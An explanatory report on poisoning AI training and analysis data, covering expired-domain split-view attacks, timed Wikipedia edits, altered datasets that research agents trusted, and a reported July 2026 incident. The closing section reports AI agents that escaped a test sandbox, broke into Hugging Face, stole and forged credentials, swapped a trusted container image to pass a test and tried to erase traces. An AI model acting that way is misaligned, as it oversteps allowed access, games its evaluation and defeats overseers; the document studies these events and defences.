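Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves from millions of websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The buyer can then choose what later users download from that domain, without changing any files in the dataset repository.

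Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how cheaply an attacker could buy expired domains and replace the images at the listed addresses in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They call the method split-view poisoning because the curator who compiled the list saw one image at an address and later users get another. The researchers bought some expired domains to find out who was still requesting images, but they did not send anyone an altered image or change any dataset.

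### Datasets without the images

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues released CommonPool, a typical list of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions, in *DataComp* (2023). According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), each row contains an image's address, its caption and details such as its size and hash. A program supplied with the dataset downloads whatever is at each address.

Curators have practical reasons for publishing lists of image URLs instead of the images themselves. The five billion images listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright or privacy law may prevent a curator from republishing other people's photographs.

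Pinning a list to one revision doesn't protect against changed images, because the list contains links to the images rather than the images themselves. Two teams that use the same revision can get different images if one visits the websites in March and the other in May.

Most differences between the images originally listed and those downloaded later are harmless. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that a website's owner can replace an image or take it down. *LEMoN* (2024) reports that a November 2024 download of the smallest version of CommonPool retrieved 9.96 million of its 12.8 million images. It attributes some of the wrong captions it found to images that had changed since the curators listed them. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding another links-only dataset with a program that had to guard against saving error pages as images. People who work with these lists are used to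 missing and mismatched images, so they would have little reason to suspect an attack if they saw another.

### What $60 could buy

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten lists of images in May and again in August 2022, from two data centres each time. They classed a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains were on sale at ordinary prices, leaving out those that speculators already held, and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

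| Dataset | Images listed | Released | On expired domains | For sale within $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1.3 billion | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
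| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Not given |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the share for sale, from 0.02% to 0.79%. Older lists are generally more exposed because their domains have had longer to expire, but a large share of a small list may be very few images. For $1,000, an attacker could control about 190 images in PubFig and at least 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. If the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues later found for some backdoors in language models, the huge recent lists are better targets.

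At July 2023 prices, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

Even a newly released list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, and on the same day the researchers found that an attacker could buy control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the images, and some of the earliest domains had expired in the meantime.

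### Counting downloads without serving poison

The attack reaches only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so it would fail if everyone reused old copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Carlini reports in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* that these domains gave the researchers control of 0.01% of each dataset.

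For a year from August 2022, the researchers' server logged each request for an image and replied with the standard "not found" error. Download programs skip images that return this error, so users received the same images as if the domains had stayed expired. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their six domains, including some from each domain, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads in six months. Many of these visitors requested the images in the same random order as the published list, which strongly suggests they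 were working through it.

The true number of people exposed was probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spreads a download over several machines or uses one of the smaller datasets extracted from LAION-2B-en.

### Choosing images by their captions

The new owner of a domain can't edit the captions because they are stored in the curator's list. But anyone can read them, so an attacker can look for domains whose captions already contain the right word.

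Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten categories, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 images that were on domains for sale and had captions mentioning the category. They replaced each category's 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model labeled six of the ten pictures with the intended category. In a similar test, an image generator's safety filter treated nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. For each picture, the researchers changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

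The researchers trained a single model for both tests because training is expensive. They also used the same picture 1,000 times, so a developer who removed duplicates before training would probably have removed nearly all of the poison. An attacker could vary the picture, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

### Looking for earlier attacks

Since the weakness had existed for years, the researchers checked whether anyone had already exploited it. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release.

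CC-3M was the easier dataset to check because the researchers had its original images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that a speculator had bought and set to answer every image request with an advertisement. This wasn't an attack on a model, but people who downloaded the dataset afterwards could no longer get the original images from that domain and might have received advertisements instead.

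For LAION-400M, the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly, too many to examine. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. The list covers 5.6 million domains, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

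Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control of what it serves. The paper's other attack, frontrunning, needs only brief control. Wikipedia's volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later.

English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They also found that roughly a third of edit reversals took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated from these figures that well-timed edits could enter the snapshot for 6.5% of articles, although Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. Wikipedias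 in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied were easier to poison than the English one.

The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and its staff acknowledged it.

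### Hash checks and their false alarms

In principle, hashes offer a simple defence against split-view poisoning. The curator hashes each image while compiling the list and publishes the hash beside the image's address. The user's program hashes whatever it downloads and discards the image if the two hashes differ. An expired domain can then still leave a gap in the dataset but can't supply a false image.

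Carlini and colleagues recommended that the maintainers of all ten datasets publish hashes of the images. Hashes are now available for six: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the free program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Gadre and colleagues published a hash for every image in CommonPool, citing Carlini and colleagues' work as the reason.

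Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program. The hashes also have to cover the images. An earlier release of LAION-5B instead included hashes of the addresses and captions, which the attack leaves unchanged.

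Like an earlier revision used for comparison, hashes reveal only later changes, so the curator has to compute them before anyone replaces an image.

The more serious drawback is the loss of good data. A website that shrinks its photographs to save space, or saves them in a newer format, changes every hash. The researchers compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

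| CC-3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| On the original list | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |
| Online with a different hash | 1.8 million |

A strict check would reject over 60% of the images that were still online. If an attacker had replaced 330 of them, or 0.01% of the list, the check would reject all 330, but only about one in every 5,500 rejected images would be poisoned. Reviewing all 1.8 million rejected images to recover the harmless ones would take 15,000 hours at 30 seconds per image.

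A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so it usually survives resizing. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) proposes an identifier that stays the same when someone saves a dataset in a different format. The identifier relies on explicit rules for which differences to ignore, and such rules would be hard to write for every way a website might crop or compress a photograph.

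The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes after they first published their findings. They also conceded that curators had a reason for omitting the checks, as when LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

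### Exposure since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of domains for sale, so the best figures are still those from 2022 and 2023. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, calls both attacks viable threats but takes its numbers from the original study. It advises users to discard images that fail a hash check, and curators to download the images on their lists again periodically and remove or flag any that have changed. The curators' check could miss an attack, because a web server can send the original image to the curator and a different one to other visitors.

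Developers still download from these lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a project that used img2dataset to fetch images from DataComp's list. By early April 2026, the project had tried about 372 million addresses, and 76% of the downloads had succeeded.

The first release of LAION-5B, one of the original targets, is no longer available because of concerns about child sexual abuse material and other unsafe content, according to *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The researchers used a filtered replacement on Hugging Face and had to test each link before using it, since a large portion of the images had disappeared. The domains that remain in a filtered list can still expire.

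Some curators avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers can do this because they believe all the images are free of copyright. Users then depend on the dataset's maintainers instead of thousands of website owners.

For language models, the more pressing danger may be text that strangers can post on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. They studied public comment sections instead, simulating the attack on saved copies of web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages and estimated that an attempt on a random page had a 0.13% chance of putting a poisoned document into the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have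 to try about 190,000 pages, some 6,500 of them with comments, to insert 250 poisoned documents.

In the same study, small models trained on such text came to favour one company over another, as intended. Later training on clean examples weakened the effect, especially in the larger models, which kept less than 15% of it. A commenter doesn't have to pose as anyone, so this is data poisoning without credential spoofing. Hashes can't prevent it because the poison is already on the page when the curator collects it.

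### Trust that comes with the address

Buying an expired domain is much like re-registering an old account name on the Hub, because in both cases the newcomer inherits other people's trust in an address without stealing a password or token. The domain's buyer doesn't need an account on the dataset repository. Protecting the list maintainers' tokens and requiring two people to approve every commit would not stop the attack, because it doesn't involve a commit.

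Criminals already exploit trust in expired domains elsewhere on the web. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a 2022 report that attackers registered the expired domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. They used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops, whose pages were still loading code from the domain eight years later.

Buying an expired domain leaves one useful trace, the new registration date. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* proposes that websites refuse to load anything from a domain registered after a chosen date. A program that downloads training images could similarly skip any domain registered after the image list was published. Unlike a hash check, this rule would keep photographs that an honest owner had only resized.

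Looking up 5.6 million domains would be slow, but one curator could do it and share the results. The rule would sometimes be wrong. In CC-3M, Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners but had only lapsed and returned to the old ones. The rule would also miss an attacker who broke into a website or bought a domain that hadn't expired, since a domain normally keeps its original registration date when sold.

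## Altered copies of real datasets and the AI agents that use them

Buying an expired domain helps an attacker only if a program still downloads files from it. AI agents that search for their own data create another opening, because they may choose a dataset nobody has used before from an unknown account. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) put altered copies of real datasets where three widely used agents could find them. The agents downloaded the copies in 84% of runs and flagged a problem in 6%.

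The Carnegie Mellon University researchers kept the altered copies in private repositories that only the agents in the experiment could access. They did not change any public datasets.

### Misleading an analysis instead of a model

Data poisoning usually affects a model during training, but the models in this experiment had not been poisoned. A scientist asks an agent a research question, and the agent looks for data, runs the statistics and writes up the result. If it picks an altered dataset, its conclusion may be wrong even though nobody has tampered with the model or the request. Gyevnár and colleagues call this indirect data poisoning.

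The attacker can do harm quickly because nobody has to train a model first. The attacker could also cite the resulting papers as independent evidence, since honest scientists published them. The researchers compare this with the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which described doubt as its product in a 1969 memo. Companies that manufactured doubt had to pay ghostwriters and recruit academics, but an attacker who misled agents wouldn't have to do either.

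A few altered rows can teach a model a backdoor, but they have less effect on some analyses. An average gives every row the same weight, so the 250 altered film reviews would barely change the overall share of positive ones. An attacker would have to alter thousands of labels to change that share noticeably, which would be easier to spot. Analyses of small subsets are more vulnerable. If one actor's films had 500 reviews, half of them negative, changing the 250 negative labels would make all the reviews positive.

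### How the researchers altered the data

For each of five topics, the researchers copied real data and made two altered versions that supported opposite false conclusions. They uploaded one version at a time, under a pseudonym, to Kaggle, GitHub, Hugging Face or the Open Science Framework (OSF), a site for sharing research data and study materials.

| Topic | Platform | Rows | What the two versions claimed |
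|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Kaggle | 594 | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Fertility in the EU and UK | GitHub | 931 | Rising, or falling, immigration is driving fertility down |
| Motivation after using generative AI | OSF | 3,562 | Using AI raises, or lowers, people's motivation for later tasks |
| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | OSF | 4.3 million | The rate at which police stop Black drivers has fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
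| Safety of self-driving cars | Hugging Face | 33,862 | Self-driving cars are more, or less, likely than human drivers to have serious accidents |

Every version included misleading documentation, such as a description of the data that argued for the false conclusion. For hiring and traffic stops, the researchers also added invented rows. These covered the years after the real datasets ended, in 2021 and mid-2018 respectively, so the original datasets had no data to contradict them. For fertility and motivation, the researchers changed existing values.

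The self-driving dataset used all of these methods and a fourth, an invented companion dataset of annual mileage. The real sources are hard to compare because one includes even minor accidents while the other lists only fatal ones, and neither gives the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The false figures made the comparison look straightforward.

### What the agents did with the copies

The researchers tested Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent received three prompts per topic, ranging from one neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. None of the prompts pointed to a particular dataset, and one researcher wrote them independently of the colleague who altered the data. Two versions of each dataset and five repetitions brought the total to 450 runs.

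The agents downloaded the altered copy in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of runs, false results reached the agent's findings without a caveat or warning. The researchers call this full success. In another 9.78%, false results appeared but the agent raised a caveat or partly detected the problem. The paper describes full success as a poisoned conclusion, but its scoring rule also counts runs in which the false results reached only the statistics. The share of runs with an unqualified false conclusion may therefore be lower than 49.56%.

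Agents flagged the copy in only 27 runs, or 6.0%. They blamed a mistake in the method or reporting in 23 of these runs and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. The attack worked about equally well in both directions, so an attacker could probably choose which false conclusion to promote.

Codex was the most resistant: the attack fully succeeded in 31.33% of its runs, compared with 55.33% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. Codex also flagged the altered copy most often, but in only 11.33% of runs, versus 4.67% for Claude Code and 2.0% for Gemini CLI.

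The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.33% with the shortest prompt to 26.67% with the one that most stressed critical analysis. This was because agents given the critical prompt downloaded the altered copy less often, and more often set it aside as unsuited to the methods requested in the prompt. Some didn't find it because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. Agents detected the tampering in 3.33% of runs with the shortest prompt and 6.0% with the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance.

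Some agents credited the copies with qualities they didn't have. One described a copy as preregistered, meaning the scientists had published their plan before collecting the data. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original also cited the copy. Agents also explained surprising false results by combining real research with claims from the misleading documentation, which would make it harder for a reader to separate the error from the real research.

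In some runs, agents accepted the altered copy of the motivation data even though they had also found the original. The copy's documentation alleged faults in the original study and described invented improvements, and these agents repeated such criticisms. An agent that compares two datasets by their descriptions will tend to favour the one whose publisher makes bolder claims.

### A five-part provenance audit

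Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two safeguards that a scientist could add as written instructions. The first told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second combined this persona with an audit of each dataset. The audit asked the agent to:

- look for credible papers that cite the dataset;
- check downloads, stars and other signs of use;
- calculate simple statistics and look for impossible or suspicious values;
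- compare the dataset with others on the same subject;
- consider whether somebody might have manipulated it.

The researchers ran another 450 trials, 150 with each safeguard and 150 with neither:

| Share of runs in which | No safeguard | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the altered copy | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results reached the findings, with or without caveats | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
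| The agent flagged the copy | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

The attack still succeeded fully in 16.67% of runs with the persona alone. It never fully succeeded in the 150 runs with the audit, although that result is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The audit also made agents more likely to identify the problem as poisoning rather than an honest error, which they did in 58.67% of runs, compared with 14.0% with the persona alone.

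The agents often missed different cases, so running all three with the audit and acting on a warning from any one of them would raise detection to 96%. This would cost more and presumably produce more false alarms.

In three runs, the audit advised against using a real dataset, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.0%. The data in all three runs had statistical oddities, so the advice may have been reasonable. But if only one audited run in 1,000 involved a poisoned dataset, a scientist would get about 20 false alarms for each poisoned dataset, and the audit would still miss almost a quarter of the poisoned ones.

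Comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of the agent's own final rating of high risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Citations and signs of use were much weaker predictors. This ranking shows what the agents relied on, not how well each check separated altered data from sound data, and another set of alterations might call for different checks.

### How far the results extend

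Keeping the repositories private protected the public but made the test less realistic. The agents reached the four platforms through a wrapper, a program that passed on their searches and made private repositories look public. The researchers told the agents to use this wrapper before searching the wider internet. Without that instruction, an agent might never look on the platform where an attacker had uploaded a copy, so the 84.22% download rate could be higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers consider this unlikely because the searches also returned many genuine datasets. When they removed the instruction in a few spot checks, the agents still looked for datasets on their own.

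All the data came in tables. An agent can quickly calculate the average of a column, but it has no equally simple test for 10,000 photographs. The topics were also social questions on which scientists often disagree, which may have made false results easier to accept. An agent might be more suspicious of data that contradicted settled physics, though a person would need more expertise to check the agent's reasoning.

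Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs. A researcher also scored 45 runs from each set by hand, and agreement with the model was 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is good overall but provides little evidence about how reliably the model scored detection in the first set, where a sample of 45 would contain only about three flagged runs. The 450 runs also used just ten altered datasets, all made by one team. Repeated runs show how consistently an agent responds to the same copy, but not how it would respond to a more skilfully altered one.

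### Two popular datasets of unknown origin

Researchers who choose their own data can make similar mistakes. In *Evidence of Unreliable Data and Poor Data Provenance in Clinical Prediction Model Research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular Kaggle datasets about stroke and diabetes. Neither came with information about when, where, why or how the data were collected. The team found 125 studies that used them to build models for predicting disease, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

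QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the research, reports that the datasets met none of nine criteria for describing where data came from, and that journals have retracted seven articles that used them. Nobody has alleged an attack. The datasets may be artificial, but that is different from someone altering them to produce a chosen result.

This case shows a weakness in the audit's first two checks. An agent would find over 100 papers that used the stroke data and a reassuring number of downloads, but popularity is poor evidence of where data came from. The statistical check would probably have worked better. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, the diabetes data had only 18 different blood-sugar values for 100,000 supposed patients. The stroke data looked suspicious because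 it was too complete. Real patients miss appointments, which leaves gaps in their records.

### A trusted publisher's name or an edited original

Gyevnár and colleagues uploaded the altered copies from unknown accounts and left the originals unchanged. They did not test a copy under a trusted publisher's name, which an attacker could upload with a stolen write token or a re-registered account. They also did not test an insider's edit of the original, so how the audit would perform in either case can only be inferred.

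Agents would probably choose an altered copy more often if it carried a trusted name. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents searching for products, hotels and research papers. When the researchers kept an item's text the same but replaced a disfavored website with a preferred one, the models chose the item more often. For research papers, the increase was 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In ordinary searches, when an item from a preferred site met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavored site, the models still chose the one from the preferred site about two-thirds of the time.

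The websites in that study were whole domains, such as Amazon's. Every dataset on Hugging Face shares a domain, so an agent would have to respond to the namespace instead. This is plausible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that many models treat a publisher's name, web address and social-media account much alike if the spellings are similar, and warns that attackers could exploit this by impersonating a brand. Instructions to ignore the source were largely ineffective in its tests, so the audit's warning about manipulation might also have less effect when the name is familiar.

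Comparing the copy with related datasets would still reveal that it conflicts with the original, but the agent would have to decide which was wrong. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found in its experiments that when sources contradicted each other, models tended to side with the more popular one. An agent might therefore conclude that the well-known publisher had corrected the data and that all other versions were out of date.

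An insider's edit would weaken the audit more. The dataset would keep its citations, downloads and stars, so the first two checks would favour the altered data. The comparison would lose its best reference, because the default download would no longer be the sound version. Independent datasets on the same subject, if any exist, could still reveal a large change. The statistical check would catch careless edits, but an insider who knew the data well could keep every value within its normal range.

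The insider could also edit a dataset that agents already use, rather than having to persuade them to pick an unfamiliar one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated small additions to web pages, such as Reddit discussions, that research agents already retrieved for many related questions. When a search returned a page with about a dozen added words, between 38% and 51% of the agents' reports mentioned the product or place those words promoted. Simple automated checks did not reliably catch the additions. This is only a rough parallel to an insider's edit of a dataset, because anyone can post on such pages and the agents were summarising text rather than analysing tables.

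None of the five audit checks compares a dataset with its earlier revisions, which would be the most direct way to find an insider's edit. A scientist could easily tell the agent to make this comparison if an earlier revision survives, but the agent would still have to distinguish a malicious change from a legitimate correction.

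## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials belonging to the platform's services. A stolen write token exposes only the datasets its owner can change, but someone who controls the platform's services might be able to change any dataset, however careful its publishers are with their tokens. The agents read private datasets and made an unmerged change to Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public datasets, which is weaker than verifying that the datasets were unchanged.

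### From an uploaded dataset to internal systems

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset. The platform's servers process uploaded datasets, for instance to show sample rows, and this one exploited weaknesses in the processing software to run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several clusters, groups of machines that run the platform's services. The Safetensors conversion service had a similar weakness because it opened strangers' files on a machine that held a trusted credential.

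OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said the agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by a group of outside researchers, puts the number of agents at 700.

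Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions over five days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. But the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, code repositories, private network and staff messaging system.

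### Which credentials allowed changes

Some of the credentials belonged to ordinary users. On 10 July, an agent found 14 of these credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted them where other agents could use them. The agents could therefore have changed those users' datasets before they broke into any of Hugging Face's servers. In an unrelated experiment in May, OpenAI's agents had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository.

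The credentials that came from Hugging Face's own systems varied in what they allowed:

| Credential | What it allowed | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key for signing access tokens | Making tokens that the platform accepted as genuine | Downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account |
| Cluster credentials | Viewing one cluster and starting programs in at least one other | Listed the contents of the first and started a program in the other |
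| Source-code credential | Reading and writing | Modified a private code repository |
| Cloud-storage credential | Access to one storage area; unclear whether this included writing | Confirmed that it worked |

The signing key was probably the most dangerous of these for dataset publishers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the key let the agents issue valid tokens themselves. They could issue one even for a user who had never leaked a token.

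OpenAI describes an agent using a forged token to download a file, but it is unclear whether such a token could also have changed a dataset. If it could, the commit would presumably have appeared under the impersonated user's name, as with a stolen token. But that user might have seen nothing wrong in their list of tokens, and cancelling all of them would probably not have stopped the forged one. To stop it, Hugging Face would have had to replace the signing key.

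Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents obtained some write permissions, although Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations. The agents also opened one store of secrets that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, and no writes to them from the machines it examined. Dubach calls these "bounded findings" because they cover only what the company looked at and don't show that the agents lacked the ability to write.

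### What the agents read and changed

In its first announcement, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and that it was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents retrieved results from a database used by the dataset servers, along with private archives and some rows from private datasets.

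By 27 July, Hugging Face had identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. They held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. Published accounts of this finding differ on what it rules out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that these were the only customer assets the agents accessed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an August version, which says that no other customer-facing assets were "affected" and adds that the agents read search metadata. The security company Elastic reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with other customers' datasets.

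An owner who wants to know whether a stranger copied their private data needs the first version. The third doesn't help them, because an agent can read a dataset without tampering with it, though tampering is the main concern for someone who trains on the data. Hugging Face may have revised its wording between July and August, or the quotations may come from different passages.

OpenAI also describes one agent that read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models and another that copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. These datasets may be among the five or may belong to Hugging Face.

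The agents wrote to public dataset repositories, though apparently not to poison anyone's training data. Machines under their control fetched new instructions from one repository every five seconds and left the results there. In another, the agents stored a private 16 MB archive, which they had encrypted and split into five parts. OpenAI says an agent "repurposed" this second repository, which could mean it had belonged to somebody else. If so, the agents added files to another publisher's repository, but nobody has reported that they altered its existing records.

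On 13 July, agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, which caused an automated system to run their code. Nobody merged the request, so the change never reached the live platform. According to Dubach, Hugging Face found that no unauthorised commit had "shipped" through its software supply chain. That fits OpenAI's account, but it would be wrong to say that there were no unauthorised commits.

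The clearest case of tampering took place inside OpenAI, where test machines got software from an internal cache. Agents replaced the cached copy of a trusted CyberGym container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) with their own version. A machine that requested the image by its usual name could then have received and run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Although this case involved software, altered film reviews could reach Team A in the same way.

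### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

On 16 July, Hugging Face used different words for its public datasets and its software, and later statements covered other assets:

| Date | Asset | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering |
| 16 July | Container images and published software packages | Verified clean |
| 16 July | Partners' and customers' data | Assessment not finished |
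| 27 July | Customers' datasets | The agents accessed five |
| By 16 August | Databases | No writes from the machines examined |
| 26 August | Private source code | The agents modified a repository, but nobody merged the change |

Verifying that a file is unchanged requires comparing it with a copy or hash that dates from before the intrusion and that the intruder could not have altered. A company can truthfully report that it found no evidence of tampering after barely looking, so the value of that claim depends on how thorough the search was.

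Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't explain how the company verified its software. This was probably manageable, because Hugging Face builds the packages itself and knows what should be in them. Public datasets are much harder to verify because there are so many and other people constantly update them. Comparing every dataset with a backup would produce a long list of changes, most of them legitimate. If a commit from 11 July changed 250 film-review labels under the maintainer's name, Hugging Face would have to ask the maintainer whether it was genuine.

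The investigators had a lot of evidence about what the agents had done. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a threat-intelligence team, reports that Hugging Face used its own logs and logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over. Hugging Face then had an AI model analyse the records, which reduced days of work to hours. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands.

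The reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and *Swarm traces* reports that agents had tried to remove traces of their work. If the 17,600 recovered actions were 99% of the total, about 180 would be missing, and a single commit could alter 250 labels. Such a commit would normally also appear in the dataset's history. Hugging Face could therefore have searched dataset histories for changes made with credentials the agents were known to hold, but it is unclear whether it did.

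The agents were apparently looking for the solutions to a test, which is another reason to think they left public datasets alone. Changing a dataset of film reviews wouldn't have helped them. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the agents did replace trusted software in OpenAI's cache when this could have helped them pass. The team writing in SC Media also found tools that went well beyond looking for solutions, and a change to a container image that had no purpose the team could identify. The image may not have been Hugging Face's, since OpenAI describes an agent adding a label to an existing image on another company's service.

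The evidence suggests that the agents probably didn't poison any public datasets. No publisher appears to have reported an unexplained change from those days. That should be enough for most users, but a team training a medical system on a particular dataset would have good reason to check it.

### What users could check for themselves

A team that saved a copy of a dataset, or a list of its row hashes, before 9 July could find any altered rows without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

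A team without an old copy could check the dataset's commit history for changes made between 9 and 13 July. This would probably find a change made with a stolen or forged token. It is less reliable against someone who controls the platform's storage, because they might be able to replace a file without making a commit. Nobody has reported that the agents had that much control. If the team had recorded a commit hash elsewhere, it could check the history against that.

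Looking at sample rows on the dataset's page would have helped little during the intrusion. The agents were running code on the servers that process datasets, so they might have been able to change what those servers displayed.

Publishers could check more than users could, because they often had the original files and knew which commits they had made. Hugging Face advised everyone to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Publishers who found an unfamiliar commit could restore the previous revision and warn users, even if they never learned who made it.

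Reading a file doesn't change it, so owners of private datasets had to rely on Hugging Face to find out whether the agents had read their data. Outsiders also couldn't tell which machines the company had examined or whether it had found every forged token. Hugging Face and OpenAI both investigated the intrusion and published their findings, which is some protection against mistakes, but OpenAI saw mainly its own agents' side of events and could not check every dataset on the Hub.

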